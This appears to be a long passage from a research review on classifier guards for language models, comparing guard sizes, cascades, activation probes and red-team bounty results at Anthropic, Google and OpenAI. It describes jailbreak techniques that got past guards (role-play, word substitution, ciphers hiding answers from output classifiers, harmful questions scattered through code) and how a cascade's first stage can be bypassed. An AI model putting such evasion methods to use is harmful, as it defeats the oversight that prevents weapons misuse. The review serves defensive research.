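The test attacks are about 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, all aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons. The team combined published jailbreak methods, methods its own testers had found against earlier prototypes, and text transformations such as ciphers and translation. It then discarded every prompt that did not get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. This filter removes attacks that would get past a guard only because they garble the request. Howe and colleagues' attacks, which use strings of stray tokens, do not avoid this problem.

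Some of the transformations also appear in the training data, so the team set aside 5,681 attacks that use methods absent from it. These include entirely new jailbreaks and some attacks designed to evade classifiers. Every attack still concerns one of the same ten questions, so the held-out set tests how well classifiers handle new attack methods more than how well they handle new requests.

The thresholds depend on harmless prompts. For its full system of input and output classifiers, the team looked for the pair of thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within these limits:

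- at most 0.5 percentage points more refusals on WildChat conversations with several turns
- at most 5 percent false positives on single WildChat prompts
- at most 5 percentage points more refusals on OR-Bench, a set of mostly harmless prompts that sound harmful.

The five-size graphs likewise show the true-positive rate at fixed false-positive limits, so differences in readiness to flag do not distort them.

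### More detection at every step up in size

Detection rose consistently with size for both input and output classifiers. The paper plots these results as curves without printing the values, so the exact percentage-point gain from each increase in size is unclear. The ordering alone is some evidence that size matters, because if size made no difference, five scores would rise in order of size only 1 time in 120.

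Larger input classifiers also lost less on the held-out attacks. This is the opposite of what Young's overfitting hypothesis predicts, and it agrees with the rough estimates from Young's own data.

The gap narrows partly because the larger classifiers are closer to 100 percent, though, which leaves less room for a difference. Suppose, hypothetically, that a small classifier catches 80 percent of all attacks and 60 percent of the held-out ones, while a large one catches 98 and 95 percent. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 3, but the small classifier's miss rate is twice as high on held-out attacks as on all attacks, and the large one's is two and a half times as high. Without the real numbers, it is hard to say how much of the improvement reflects better generalization.

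Output classifiers did better on the held-out attacks than on the full set. Sharma and colleagues offer two explanations. The new transformations alter the prompt, which the output classifier doesn't receive, so the answers it classifies are not necessarily unfamiliar. The held-out jailbreaks were also more likely to impair the guarded model, and the resulting clumsy answers may have looked more suspicious. Therefore, only the input classifiers' results are evidence of how size affects performance on unfamiliar attacks.

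Cunningham, Peng and colleagues partially replicated this result. They retrained the same five models as input classifiers for biological weapons, on about 70,000 prompts, and averaged the results over three orderings of the training data. Their test included about 2,500 prompts that human attackers had written against other Anthropic classifiers. XL again did best on a measure that covers false-positive rates from 0.1 to 10 percent, so its advantage does not depend on one choice of threshold.

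In the same study, the team froze most of XL and retrained only its last layer. The resulting classifier did about as well on the test as a fully trained L, even though it fitted held-back examples of the training data less well than fully trained models with similar test scores. This suggests that XL's advantage in recognizing unfamiliar attacks came more from what it had learned before guard training than from its extra capacity to learn from the guard data.

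### False alarms on chemistry questions

A guard against chemical weapons has to distinguish dangerous questions from those a chemist would ask at work. The guards that Sharma and colleagues built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a set of mostly school- and college-level exam questions. On GPQA, which has graduate-level questions, they wrongly flagged 26 percent.

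When the team set the five classifiers to catch the same share of attacks, the larger ones also generally flagged fewer of the exam questions. The team concludes that the false alarms come mainly from limited ability and should decline as models improve. However, it compared the classifiers at a detection rate of only 20 percent, far below what an operator would want, and the differences between sizes could be larger or smaller at a realistic rate.

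These false alarms may explain why size matters more for Anthropic's guards than for spam filters. If an attacker replaces the name of a nerve agent with a harmless word, recognizing the agent from the rest of the description takes knowledge of chemistry, and larger models have more of it. Howe and colleagues' results with moved attack strings also fit this explanation.

### Data, transformations and better rules

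Sharma and colleagues also varied the training while keeping the model fixed. They trained Haiku classifiers on as little as 1/64 of the data, and detection improved substantially with more data. Using a quarter of the data, they also varied the number of transformations from 1 to 66 for the input classifier and from 0 to 11 for the output classifier, and found that more transformations generally helped.

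These results are again curves without printed values, so they do not establish whether 64 times the data helps more than 170 times the parameters. The team also varied size and data separately, so the results do not show whether a larger guard needs less data. That seems to be the case for probes, since Wu and Wei (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* that probes on larger models needed fewer labels to approach their best performance.

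The paper reports that adding synthetic examples for the harmless half of the constitution improved robustness by more than 40 percent, compared with using only a fixed pool of ordinary harmless prompts as the harmless training data. The synthetic examples teach the classifier to distinguish harmless chemistry from harmful chemistry, so fewer harmless prompts get high scores. The team can then lower the threshold without exceeding its false-positive limits. This improves detection, which an operator could mistake for the effect of a better model.

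Better data adds nothing to running costs, but a larger guard does, and the amount depends on whether it checks inputs or outputs. In a sample of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, the average input was 19,323 tokens long and the average answer 607. The two Haiku guards together added 23.7 percent to the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model. Since the guards are the same size and each reads its text once, the output classifier accounts for about 3 percent of that added cost, or 0.7 percentage points. Quadrupling the output classifier's cost per token would raise the total by about 2 points, while quadrupling the input classifier's would raise it by 69. A developer can therefore try a larger output classifier at little extra cost, and detection on the output side also rose with size.

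### A smaller trained guard against a larger prompted one

Sharma and colleagues compared their Haiku guards with Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted to act as a guard. They tried Sonnet with no examples, with written reasoning before the verdict, and with 32 examples in the prompt. The Haiku guards blocked the most jailbreaks, added the fewest refusals and cost the least to run.

The team gave Sonnet equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, chosen from cases it had got wrong without any. Sonnet's detection generally improved as the number of examples grew from 2 to 32, but remained worse than that of the smaller trained classifier. Special training evidently made up for the difference in size, much as it did for gpt-oss-safeguard.

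### Limits of the size comparison

The five models differ in training text as well as size. According to Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, Anthropic pretrained each on an amount of text proportional to its number of parameters. XL would therefore have been trained on about 170 times as much text as XS, using some 28,000 times as much pretraining compute. The Pythia models were all trained on the same amount of text, and developers of small open models often train them on trillions of tokens. A guard built on a small model with that much training might come closer to the large ones than XS did, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues acknowledge that small models may be able to do better than theirs did.

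Using the same hyperparameters for every size simplifies the comparison but may make it unfair. The best learning rate often varies with model size, so a setting that suits XL could reduce XS's performance.

The bigger limitation is that every size was tested on the same prompts, and nobody looked for weaknesses specific to XL. The experiment therefore does not measure how much harder a larger guard is to break.

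### Human attackers and the move from Sonnet to Haiku

Anthropic did test its guards against people who adapted their attacks, but at only one size at a time. In the main test, it invited 405 people through the bug-bounty company HackerOne, and 183 of them took an active part over two months. They attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was protected by input and output classifiers also built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They were looking for a universal jailbreak for ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a successful report.

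Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. One seemed to, but a software error had let up to 128 tokens through after the guard flagged the answer. The most successful attackers mostly exploited the grading. They asked vague, innocent-sounding questions or requested very long answers, and got enough of the expected technical terms to score points without getting usable instructions.

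The prototype achieved this while refusing about 44 percent of Claude.ai traffic. Because the threshold was so low, the result shows little about how well the same guards would have resisted attacks at a threshold customers would accept.

The team then switched to the smaller Haiku, which cut both costs and refusals:

| Version | Guards built from | Effect on Claude.ai traffic | Attacks used in the test |
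|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 44% refused | People attacking this system |
| Improved version | Claude 3.5 Haiku | About 1.74% refused | Replays of attacks on the prototype |
| Chemical-weapons version | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.38 percentage points more refusals | About 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks |

On the replayed attacks, the improved Haiku guards let fewer through than the Sonnet guards had, with about one twenty-fifth of the refusals. The team had also expanded the harmless rules, recalibrated the thresholds and added transformations, so this result doesn't show that smaller guards are better, which would contradict the five-size experiment. The replay also favors the newer guards, because nobody had aimed these attacks at them. The result does show that better training and calibration can more than make up for a smaller model, at least against attacks aimed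 at another system.

The 0.38-point figure for the chemical-weapons version is uncertain. It amounts to 19 of 5,000 sampled conversations, and Anthropic described the increase as not statistically significant when it announced the method in February 2025. Refusals also affect some users more than others. In a sample of 1,000 harmless chemistry conversations from WildChat, the guards blocked 3.4 percent that the guarded model had not already refused.

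A second public test, in February 2025, used eight questions about chemical weapons and ran for a week, during which Anthropic left the guards unchanged. According to the announcement, 339 participants passed at least one question, and together they spent about 3,700 hours on the test. Four participants passed all eight questions, all in the last two days, and one of them used a universal jailbreak. Successful methods included role-play, replacing incriminating words with innocent ones, and using ciphers to hide the answer from the output classifier. Cunningham and colleagues later addressed the cipher weakness with exchange classifiers.

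The announcement does not give the size of the guards in this test, and Anthropic did not repeat the test with larger or smaller ones. A useful comparison between sizes would take far more hours of testing. If attackers find universal jailbreaks at random and at a constant rate, one success in 3,700 hours is consistent with a true average of anywhere from about 660 to nearly 150,000 hours per success (a 95 percent interval). A test of this length might therefore miss a tenfold difference in how long two guards withstand attack.

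## Small classifiers combined: cascades and probes

After the five-size experiment, Anthropic's work on guards shifted from the size of classifiers to how they are arranged. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., January 2026) compares four systems, the last of which uses the least compute, about one fortieth as much as the most demanding. Paid outsiders attacked all four and succeeded least often against the last, but this ranking is based on very small counts.

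### Four systems, from two classifiers to a probe

All four systems guard against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The attackers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on eight such questions. The team calls a vulnerability high-risk if one strategy gets answers to at least six of the eight, and each of those answers scores at least half as high for detail as an unguarded model's answer.

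| System | Guards | Relative cost | Vulnerabilities / attempts | Per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Claude 3.5 Haiku for inputs, a smaller model for outputs | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.0100–0.0320 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.0011–0.0320 | 0.038% |
| Cascade | A model a third the size of Haiku 4.5, then Haiku 4.5 | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0029–0.0205 | 0.036% |
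| Probe system | A linear probe, then the probe and Haiku 4.5 together | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.0281 | 0.050% |

The separate classifiers follow the design Sharma and colleagues used. Attackers got past them by scattering a harmful question through harmless-looking code, or by having the guarded model answer in code words.

The exchange classifier replaces both guards. It reads the prompt, then checks the answer in batches of tokens while keeping the prompt in view. It needed no special training because the team gave the existing input classifier the answers as well. The vulnerability rate fell by about half, and the cost rose by half because a Haiku-sized model now read the answers too. This step both enlarged the output guard and gave it the prompt, so the test cannot separate the two effects. The cost also rose much more than the token counts from Claude.ai would suggest,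 so the cost of a larger output guard probably depends heavily on the traffic and on how the operator runs the guard.

In the cascade, a small classifier screens everything and passes about 10 percent of traffic to a larger one. The small classifier can be fairly inaccurate, because a false alarm leads to a second check and not to a refusal. The team set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal tests. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give the cost of such an arrangement as

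C = C₁ + f · C₂,

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of harmless traffic that reaches the second. If the large classifier costs 1 unit, the cascade costs 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 units, and the small classifier accounts for 77 percent of that. The cascade was 5.4 times cheaper than the exchange classifier, but a factor of 3 came from the newer Haiku model and more efficient software. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade itself.

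The cascade's first stage used most of its compute, so the team replaced that stage with a linear probe, which uses almost none. The probe passes 5.5 percent of traffic to Haiku 4.5, so total compute falls to about 0.055 units, an eighth of what the cascade used. For those exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times Haiku's. Anthropic estimates that the whole system would add roughly 1 percent to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

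### What 21 vulnerabilities can show

The four intervals in the table all overlap. They assume that vulnerabilities turn up at random and at a constant rate (a Poisson process). If the probe system were as easy to break as the separate classifiers, a result at least this favorable to it would occur about 15 percent of the time. For the exchange classifier, the figure is about 25 percent. At the observed rates, the probe system would need about eight times as many attempts for its interval to stop overlapping that of the separate classifiers.

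Pooling the three systems that read whole exchanges gives somewhat stronger evidence. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, or 0.0081 per thousand. If these systems were no more robust than the separate classifiers, a gap this large in their favor would occur by chance 4 to 5 percent of the time. That figure is probably too low, because one skilled attacker can find several related vulnerabilities, so the Poisson intervals understate the uncertainty.

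The guarded model also changed between tests. The separate classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange classifier and the cascade guarded Claude Opus 4, and the probe system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, so part of the difference in results may come from the guarded models' own refusals. Cunningham and colleagues think the change from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 had little effect, because the classifiers had mattered most in earlier tests.

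For the cascade and the probe system, the team replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and showed attackers sample questions with the grading criteria. These changes should have helped the attackers. The team also stopped counting attempts against a fixed limit, which may have changed how many attempts attackers made for each success.

The pattern is similar for attacks that got answers to all eight questions. Attackers found four against the separate classifiers, after an average of 27 hours by their own estimates, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none against the cascade or the probe system. However, experts working outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty participants had therefore missed weaknesses that better-equipped attackers could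 find, and the paper reports no comparable expert result for the probe system. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the probe system without finding a complete jailbreak, which is consistent with a true average as short as 470 hours per complete jailbreak.

How readily each system flags traffic does not explain the whole ranking, because the separate classifiers refused the most traffic and still had the most vulnerabilities. It may explain part of the probe system's lead over the cascade, since the probe system refused about 40 percent more traffic. However, the two refusal rates come from different traffic, and the probe system's was measured in a month-long trial in which it scored real conversations with Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic describes the probe system's 0.05 percent rate as an 87 percent drop from the 0.38 percentage points that Sharma and colleagues measured. Compared with the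 separate classifiers in the table, the drop is 32 percent.

There is therefore strong evidence that compute use fell, but not that robustness improved. The probe system's interval is even consistent with it being somewhat easier to break than the separate classifiers.

### How the probe works

For each token t, the probe joins the guarded model's activations from all layers into one long vector ψ_t and computes

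z_t = W · ψ_t + b and p_t = σ(z_t).

W contains one weight for each number in the vector, b is a constant, and the function σ turns the raw score z_t into a probability. Only W and b need training.

For a guarded model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, the probe has about 188,000 weights. At two operations per weight, it performs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate guard with 4 billion parameters performs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

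A probe that judges each token alone raises false alarms whenever a single token happens to score high. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the raw scores over the last 16 tokens. In use they replace this with a running average,

a_t = α · z_t + (1 − α) · a_(t−1),

which requires storing only one number between tokens. The constant α, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly old scores fade.

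The training labels cause another difficulty. Each label covers a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange usually starts with harmless text. Training every token toward the label would teach the probe to be suspicious of ordinary openings. The team instead weights each token's error by

w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_k / τ),

where z̄_t is the averaged score, the sum runs over all scored positions k, and τ is set to 1. If three positions have scores of −4, −4 and 2, the last gets more than 99 percent of the weight. In a harmful exchange, the probe can thus score the harmless opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, most of the penalty falls on the most suspicious token, which is the one that would have triggered a refusal.

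Both changes reduced successful attacks, and combining them worked best. The combination also did better than the training method based on the highest score so far, which Sharma and colleagues had used for their output classifier. Using fewer layers made the probe worse.

### The probe against small external classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe, which read the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, with the two classifiers from the cascade on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. They set all three to refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat. The probe let through about 1.4 percent of the attacks, fewer than the smaller classifier and slightly more than the larger one, Haiku 4.5. The larger classifier thus did better than the smaller one, as in the five-size experiment, but the probe nearly matched it with a tiny fraction of the parameters.

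Pairs did better than single classifiers. Averaging the scores of the two external classifiers helped a little, and averaging the scores of the probe and Haiku 4.5 gave the lowest attack success rate of all. The weights were chosen on the test data, which favors the pairs, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and Haiku 4.5.

The likely reason is that the probe makes different mistakes from Haiku. When the team ranked the attacks by each classifier's score, the probe's and Haiku's rankings were less alike than those of the two external classifiers. Suppose the threshold is 0 and Haiku gives an attack a score of −2. If the other external classifier gives it −1, the average is −1.5, which is below the threshold, and the attack passes. If the probe gives it 3, the average is 0.5 and the pair catches it.

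External classifiers process the text separately, whereas the probe uses the internal representations that the guarded model computes to answer it. Those representations may have captured something that a smaller guard missed. The choice of test may also have exaggerated the probe's advantage. Nobody had yet tried to fool the probe, and if most of the attackers had been working against external classifiers, their surviving attacks would have been the ones that such classifiers tend to miss. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests, which the attack success rate does not measure.

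On this test, a cascade of the probe and Haiku was more robust than Haiku alone and used a hundredth of the compute. The saving is smaller in production, where the cascade passes 5.5 percent of traffic to Haiku and uses about one-eighteenth of the compute needed to run Haiku on everything.

### A small probe on a large model

A probe's parameter count is a poor measure of its ability, because the guarded model has already done nearly all the interpretation of the text. A probe with 188,000 weights on a model with tens of billions of parameters is better described as a small addition to a large classifier than as a small classifier.

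The earlier experiments by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues show that parameter count matters little. They trained a probe on the average activation over a whole prompt. When the probe scored that average, it did worse than XS, the smallest of the five classifiers, because averaging obscured short harmful passages. When the same trained probe scored every token and took the peak of a running average, it ranked between S and M.

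A probe avoids extra computation by the large model only if that model has already read the text and the operator has kept its activations, as *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) points out. Checking any other text takes a full pass through the model. In timings from *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), a probe took 4 milliseconds when it shared a pass with the guarded model and 26 milliseconds when it ran by itself, while separate guards with 7 to 9 billion parameters took 50 to 90 milliseconds. Operators also have to retrain a probe for every new guarded model, whereas they can keep the same external guard.

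An operator can also reuse the entire guarded model as a classifier. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic adds a short instruction after each of Claude's answers, asking the model to assess the conversation's safety. The intermediate results for the conversation are still in memory, so the check only requires processing the instruction and generating a few tokens. At a 1 percent false-positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones.

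This guard is the same size as the model it guards, and Zhang and colleagues report that it improves as the models do. But it runs after the model answers and mainly helps find misuse for review. The comparison with another classifier also leaves out anything both missed.

### Google's probes and three sizes of Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested probes in another domain, cyberattacks. They trained the probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared them with three Gemini models of different sizes, prompted to classify requests. Pro is the most expensive of the three and Flash-Lite the cheapest. The weighted error in the table counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

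| Guard | Harmless security requests flagged | Plain attacks missed | Attacks in very long prompts missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Newly written jailbreaks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 10.6% | 33.9% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 25.5% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 10.6% | 41.8% | 3.71% |
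| Google's selected probe | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Simple averaging probe | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |

Flash is better than Flash-Lite in every column, which is a real gain in ability. Pro misses more attacks of every kind than Flash but flags half as many harmless security requests, so it may just be less likely to flag requests in general. Because the prompted models give a verdict with no threshold to adjust, the table cannot show which would be better at an equal false-positive rate.

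The selected probe has a lower weighted error than Flash-Lite, the cheapest separate guard, at a tiny fraction of its cost. The probe uses the highest average score over any ten consecutive tokens, whereas the simple probe averages scores over the whole prompt. That difference largely explains why the simple probe misses nearly every attack hidden in a prompt of up to a million tokens. Training on long prompts is an alternative, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

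Kramár and colleagues also built cascades in which the probe decides clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a Gemini model. A cascade with Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. Flash also did better than Pro as the second stage at every level of spending, so the team recommends it. This is one of the few cases in which a developer explains why it prefers a smaller guard. The error bars are wide, however, and most differences between cascades fall within them.

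### The first stage as the weak point

If the first stage of a cascade can only pass or escalate an input, the cascade misses every attack that the first stage passes. If the first stage escalates 97 percent of attacks and the second flags 98 percent of those, the cascade catches about 95 percent. An attacker who learns to avoid triggering the first stage can push its escalation rate toward zero, and a larger second stage then makes no difference.

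This weakness does not show up in tests on fixed attack sets. In those run by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, some cascades slightly outperformed the large classifier used as their second stage. They attribute this to the two stages making different mistakes, which let the first stage screen out many false alarms that the second would have raised but few of the attacks it would have caught. They warn that this advantage may disappear if attackers can easily find prompts that the first stage ignores.

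Outside the large AI companies, *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) identifies a related failure in a three-stage cascade that starts with classifiers light enough to run on CPUs. These classifiers can be confidently wrong on unfamiliar text, and the cascade then doesn't pass that text to a later stage. SafeRoute, which the same paper discusses, trains a separate router to decide which prompts are hard enough to need a larger guard, instead of relying on the small guard's confidence.

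Researchers have not settled whether a probe makes a safer first stage than a small language model. Anthropic argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its final output. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had earlier cautioned that probes might do worse under direct attack, in part because they are built into the model being attacked. Google's results support this caution. The selected probe missed only 2.4 percent of known jailbreaks but 42.5 percent of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro newly wrote as stories, and Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. The result for Anthropic's probe system is more encouraging, with one vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts, but Haiku 4.5 also helped judge every exchange that the probe escalated.

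### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a two-stage system in which a fast classifier decides only whether a conversation concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model judges whether the content is dangerous enough to block. Recognizing a topic takes less understanding than recognizing a jailbreak, so a small model may be enough for the first stage. However, every harmless biology question then goes to the reasoning model, which takes more compute.

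The topic classifier had 96.0 percent recall and 73.7 percent precision. The reasoning model had 83.8 percent recall and 64.7 percent precision on a deliberately hard test set, which included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. Multiplying the two recalls would not give the whole system's recall, because the test sets differ.

Attackers on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan submitted 277 successful jailbreaks of the guarded model in 28,367 attempts. OpenAI reviewed 60 of them and found that the monitor would have blocked 58, while the other two were grading errors. The UK AI Security Institute, which had inside information about the monitor, found one jailbreak that evaded every layer.

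By September 2026, OpenAI's first tier also included classifiers that read the guarded model's activations, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). These work alongside an updated topic classifier, and a flag from either sends the conversation to the second tier. OpenAI trains the activation classifiers separately for each model. The second tier is a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, but the card does not specify whether it is closer in size to the 20B or the 120B version.

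Four outside companies attacked Astra and its safeguards. They were told which stage had blocked them, but none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated search, which could also read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that produced help developing exploits, and OpenAI then added protections against them. These tests covered the model and its safeguards together, so they cannot show how much of the resistance came from either tier of the monitor.

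## Enlarging the guard or enlarging the guarded model

Comparing the value of a larger guard with that of a larger guarded model requires separating two failures that tests of whole systems record together. With an input classifier, an attack succeeds only if the guard misses the prompt and the guarded model then complies:

P(success) = P(miss) × P(comply, given a miss).

The attack success rate is the product of two failure rates, the guard's and the model's. Halving either one halves the result, so a developer gains most from whichever enlargement gives the bigger proportional reduction for its cost. The same is true of an output classifier, where the model complies first and the guard then misses the answer.

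### When both fail on the same attacks

If the two failures were independent, the second factor would equal the rate at which the guarded model complies with attacks in general. In practice it can be higher, because a convincing cover story may fool both models. It can also be lower, because disguising a request heavily enough to fool the guard may leave the guarded model unable to give a harmful answer.

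Wang and colleagues ran 1,000 jailbreaks collected from the internet against two models, Llama-3 8B and Vicuna 13B, with and without the original Llama Guard screening the prompts. They counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o gave the model's answer the highest score on a five-point harmfulness scale.

| Guarded model | Success without a guard | Missed by the guard | Success with the guard, if failures were independent | Success with the guard, measured |
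|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 7.8% | 56.3% | 4.4% | 6.2% |
| Vicuna 13B | 47.4% | 56.3% | 26.7% | 19.4% |

The guard protected Llama-3 less, and Vicuna more, than it would have if its misses were unrelated to which prompts drew harmful answers. Llama-3 gave harmful answers to 11 percent of the prompts that the guard missed, but to only about 4 percent of those it caught. For Vicuna, the figures were 34 and 64 percent. One possible explanation is that Vicuna answers nearly anything, so its most harmful answers come from blatant requests, which the guard catches, while Llama-3 refuses most blatant requests, and the subtler ones that get past it also tend to get past the guard.

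The overlap was more extreme in another of their tests. The guard WildGuard flagged about 20 percent of 315 harmful prompts in Bengali, but none of the 14 or so that Llama-3 answered harmfully. If the guard and the model failed independently, that would happen only about 4 percent of the time.

Research on other tasks also suggests that language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between accurate models, and between models that share a developer or a base architecture. Many guards share both with the model they protect. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), two models judged the same factual claims, and their errors had a correlation of 0.25.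 The errors of probes on the models' activations had a correlation of 0.28, so probing did not make the errors more independent.

A correlation of that size would matter a great deal for a guard. If the guard misses a share a of attacks, the guarded model complies with a share b, and the correlation between the two failures is ρ, then

P(success) = ab + ρ · √(a(1 − a) · b(1 − b)).

With a = 5 percent, b = 10 percent and independent failures, 0.5 percent of attacks succeed. If ρ = 0.25 instead, 2.1 percent succeed. Halving the guard's miss rate then cuts the success rate by only about a third, to 1.4 percent, and halving the guarded model's compliance rate does about the same. These studies did not measure jailbreaks, so 0.25 is only an illustration.

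The formula also describes a fixed set of attacks, but an attacker who can keep trying will look for prompts on which both models fail. Sharma and colleagues observed that attackers tend to target the weakest component of a system.

### Safety training and classifiers against the same attacks

Anthropic has compared the two defenses directly. Sharma and colleagues ran a random 10 percent of the prompts from their first bug-bounty test against several versions of the system. They counted an attack as successful if the answer was at least half as detailed as one from a model without safety training. About 16 percent succeeded against a model with no safety training and no guard, and about 14 percent against the safety-trained model. Adding an input classifier cut the rate to 2 percent, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5 percent.

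Safety training thus stopped about an eighth of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, while the two classifiers stopped more than 95 percent of the rest. The starting rate of 16 percent is low, probably because participants had reworded the questions so much that even a model that never refused would not have given the expected answer.

The comparison probably overstates how well the classifiers work, because it used the prototypes that refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic. The sample may also understate the value of safety training, because participants knew how the system worked and had little reason to submit plain requests, which safety training stops best.

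The second comparison tested the chemical-weapons guards built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refused far less traffic, on synthetic jailbreaks whose methods the team had kept out of the training data. Here an attack counted as successful only if the answer covered at least a quarter of the topics in an unrestricted answer, including at least two harmful ones. The safety-trained model alone blocked 14 percent of the attacks, and the guarded system blocked 95 percent. Because the team had already discarded prompts that failed against a model without safety training, the 14 percent is roughly what safety training contributed on this set.

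The guarded model complied with 86 percent of these attacks. If the guard's failures were independent of the model's, the guard would have to miss about 6 percent of the attacks for total success to fall to 5 percent. Making the guarded model refuse half of the attacks it had answered would have prevented far fewer successes than adding the guard did.

Citing this work, Cunningham and colleagues call the robustness of the classifiers "the primary determinant" of the whole system's robustness. That supports devoting resources to guards, but it does not show that those resources should go to a larger guard. Adding a guard lowers the miss rate from 100 percent to the guard's own miss rate, whereas enlarging the guard only improves on that rate. Anthropic's five-size experiment is better evidence that enlarging helps, but it did not measure how often the guarded model would have complied with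 the extra attacks that the larger classifiers caught. The comparison with safety training also provides no evidence about enlarging the guarded model, because that model stayed the same size throughout.

Guarded models have also improved since. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes automated attacks on Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, based on 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Fixed disguises almost never worked, but an adaptive search succeeded 10 to 12 percent of the time on prompts that the models answered. The success rate of one-shot persuasion ranged from 0.7 to 9.5 percent, and robustness did not rise steadily from version to version. Anthropic does not publish the sizes of these models, so the results cannot separate the effect of size from that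 of training.

### Larger guarded models

The most controlled evidence on the effect of the guarded model's size comes from the chat versions of Qwen2.5. Howe and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on harmful questions from the StrongREJECT benchmark, then attacked them with GCG, the token-string search they also used against classifiers. The larger the model, the less often the attack made it answer a question it had refused before.

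The larger models also refused more without any attack. The 0.5B model refused 55.6 percent of the plain questions, and the 14B model refused 98.1 percent. Compliance therefore fell from about 44 percent to 2 percent, a bigger change than between any neighboring sizes in the guard families. Most of that gain comes from recognizing and refusing harmful requests, which a guard can also do. Models larger than 14B have little room to improve on plain requests, and commercial chatbots are probably much larger than that.

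Howe and colleagues attribute the trend under attack to safety training. Larger models may learn more from each safety training example, as their larger classifiers did in adversarial training. If so, a developer who enlarges the guarded model without repeating the safety training should not expect the same gain.

Model size helps less against some other attacks. Howe and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Ganguli and others that compared just three model sizes and found only a weak link between size and resistance to human attackers. They also cite work by Anil and others on attacks that fill the prompt with examples of a model complying. These attacks often work better on larger models, which learn more readily from examples in the prompt, an ability that also makes them more useful.

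Niloy and Rahaman's *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven open chat models from five developers, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On November 1, 2026, they gave each model 250 prompts, including plain requests, role-plays and simple disguises. Larger models tended to give harmful or partly harmful answers less often, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success. The correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), and Niloy and Rahaman conclude that size does not predict robustness. But with only seven models, a correlation would have to be stronger than about −0.75 to be significant, so the test could easily miss a real effect.

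The result also depends on what counts as harmful. The judge rated most of the successes only partly harmful. Counting only fully harmful answers changes the correlation to about +0.3, calculated from the published rates, so the larger models look slightly worse. The 14B model, Phi-4, goes from third safest to second least safe. The judge was a copy of Phi-4, and nobody has validated it against human ratings.

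Differences in training explain the results of this test better than size does. Mistral 7B gave harmful or partly harmful answers to 62.0 percent of the prompts and Qwen2.5 7B to 29.2 percent, although the two are almost the same size. The 3B Llama model, at 30.8 percent, did about as well as Qwen2.5 7B.

### The same guards on two guarded models

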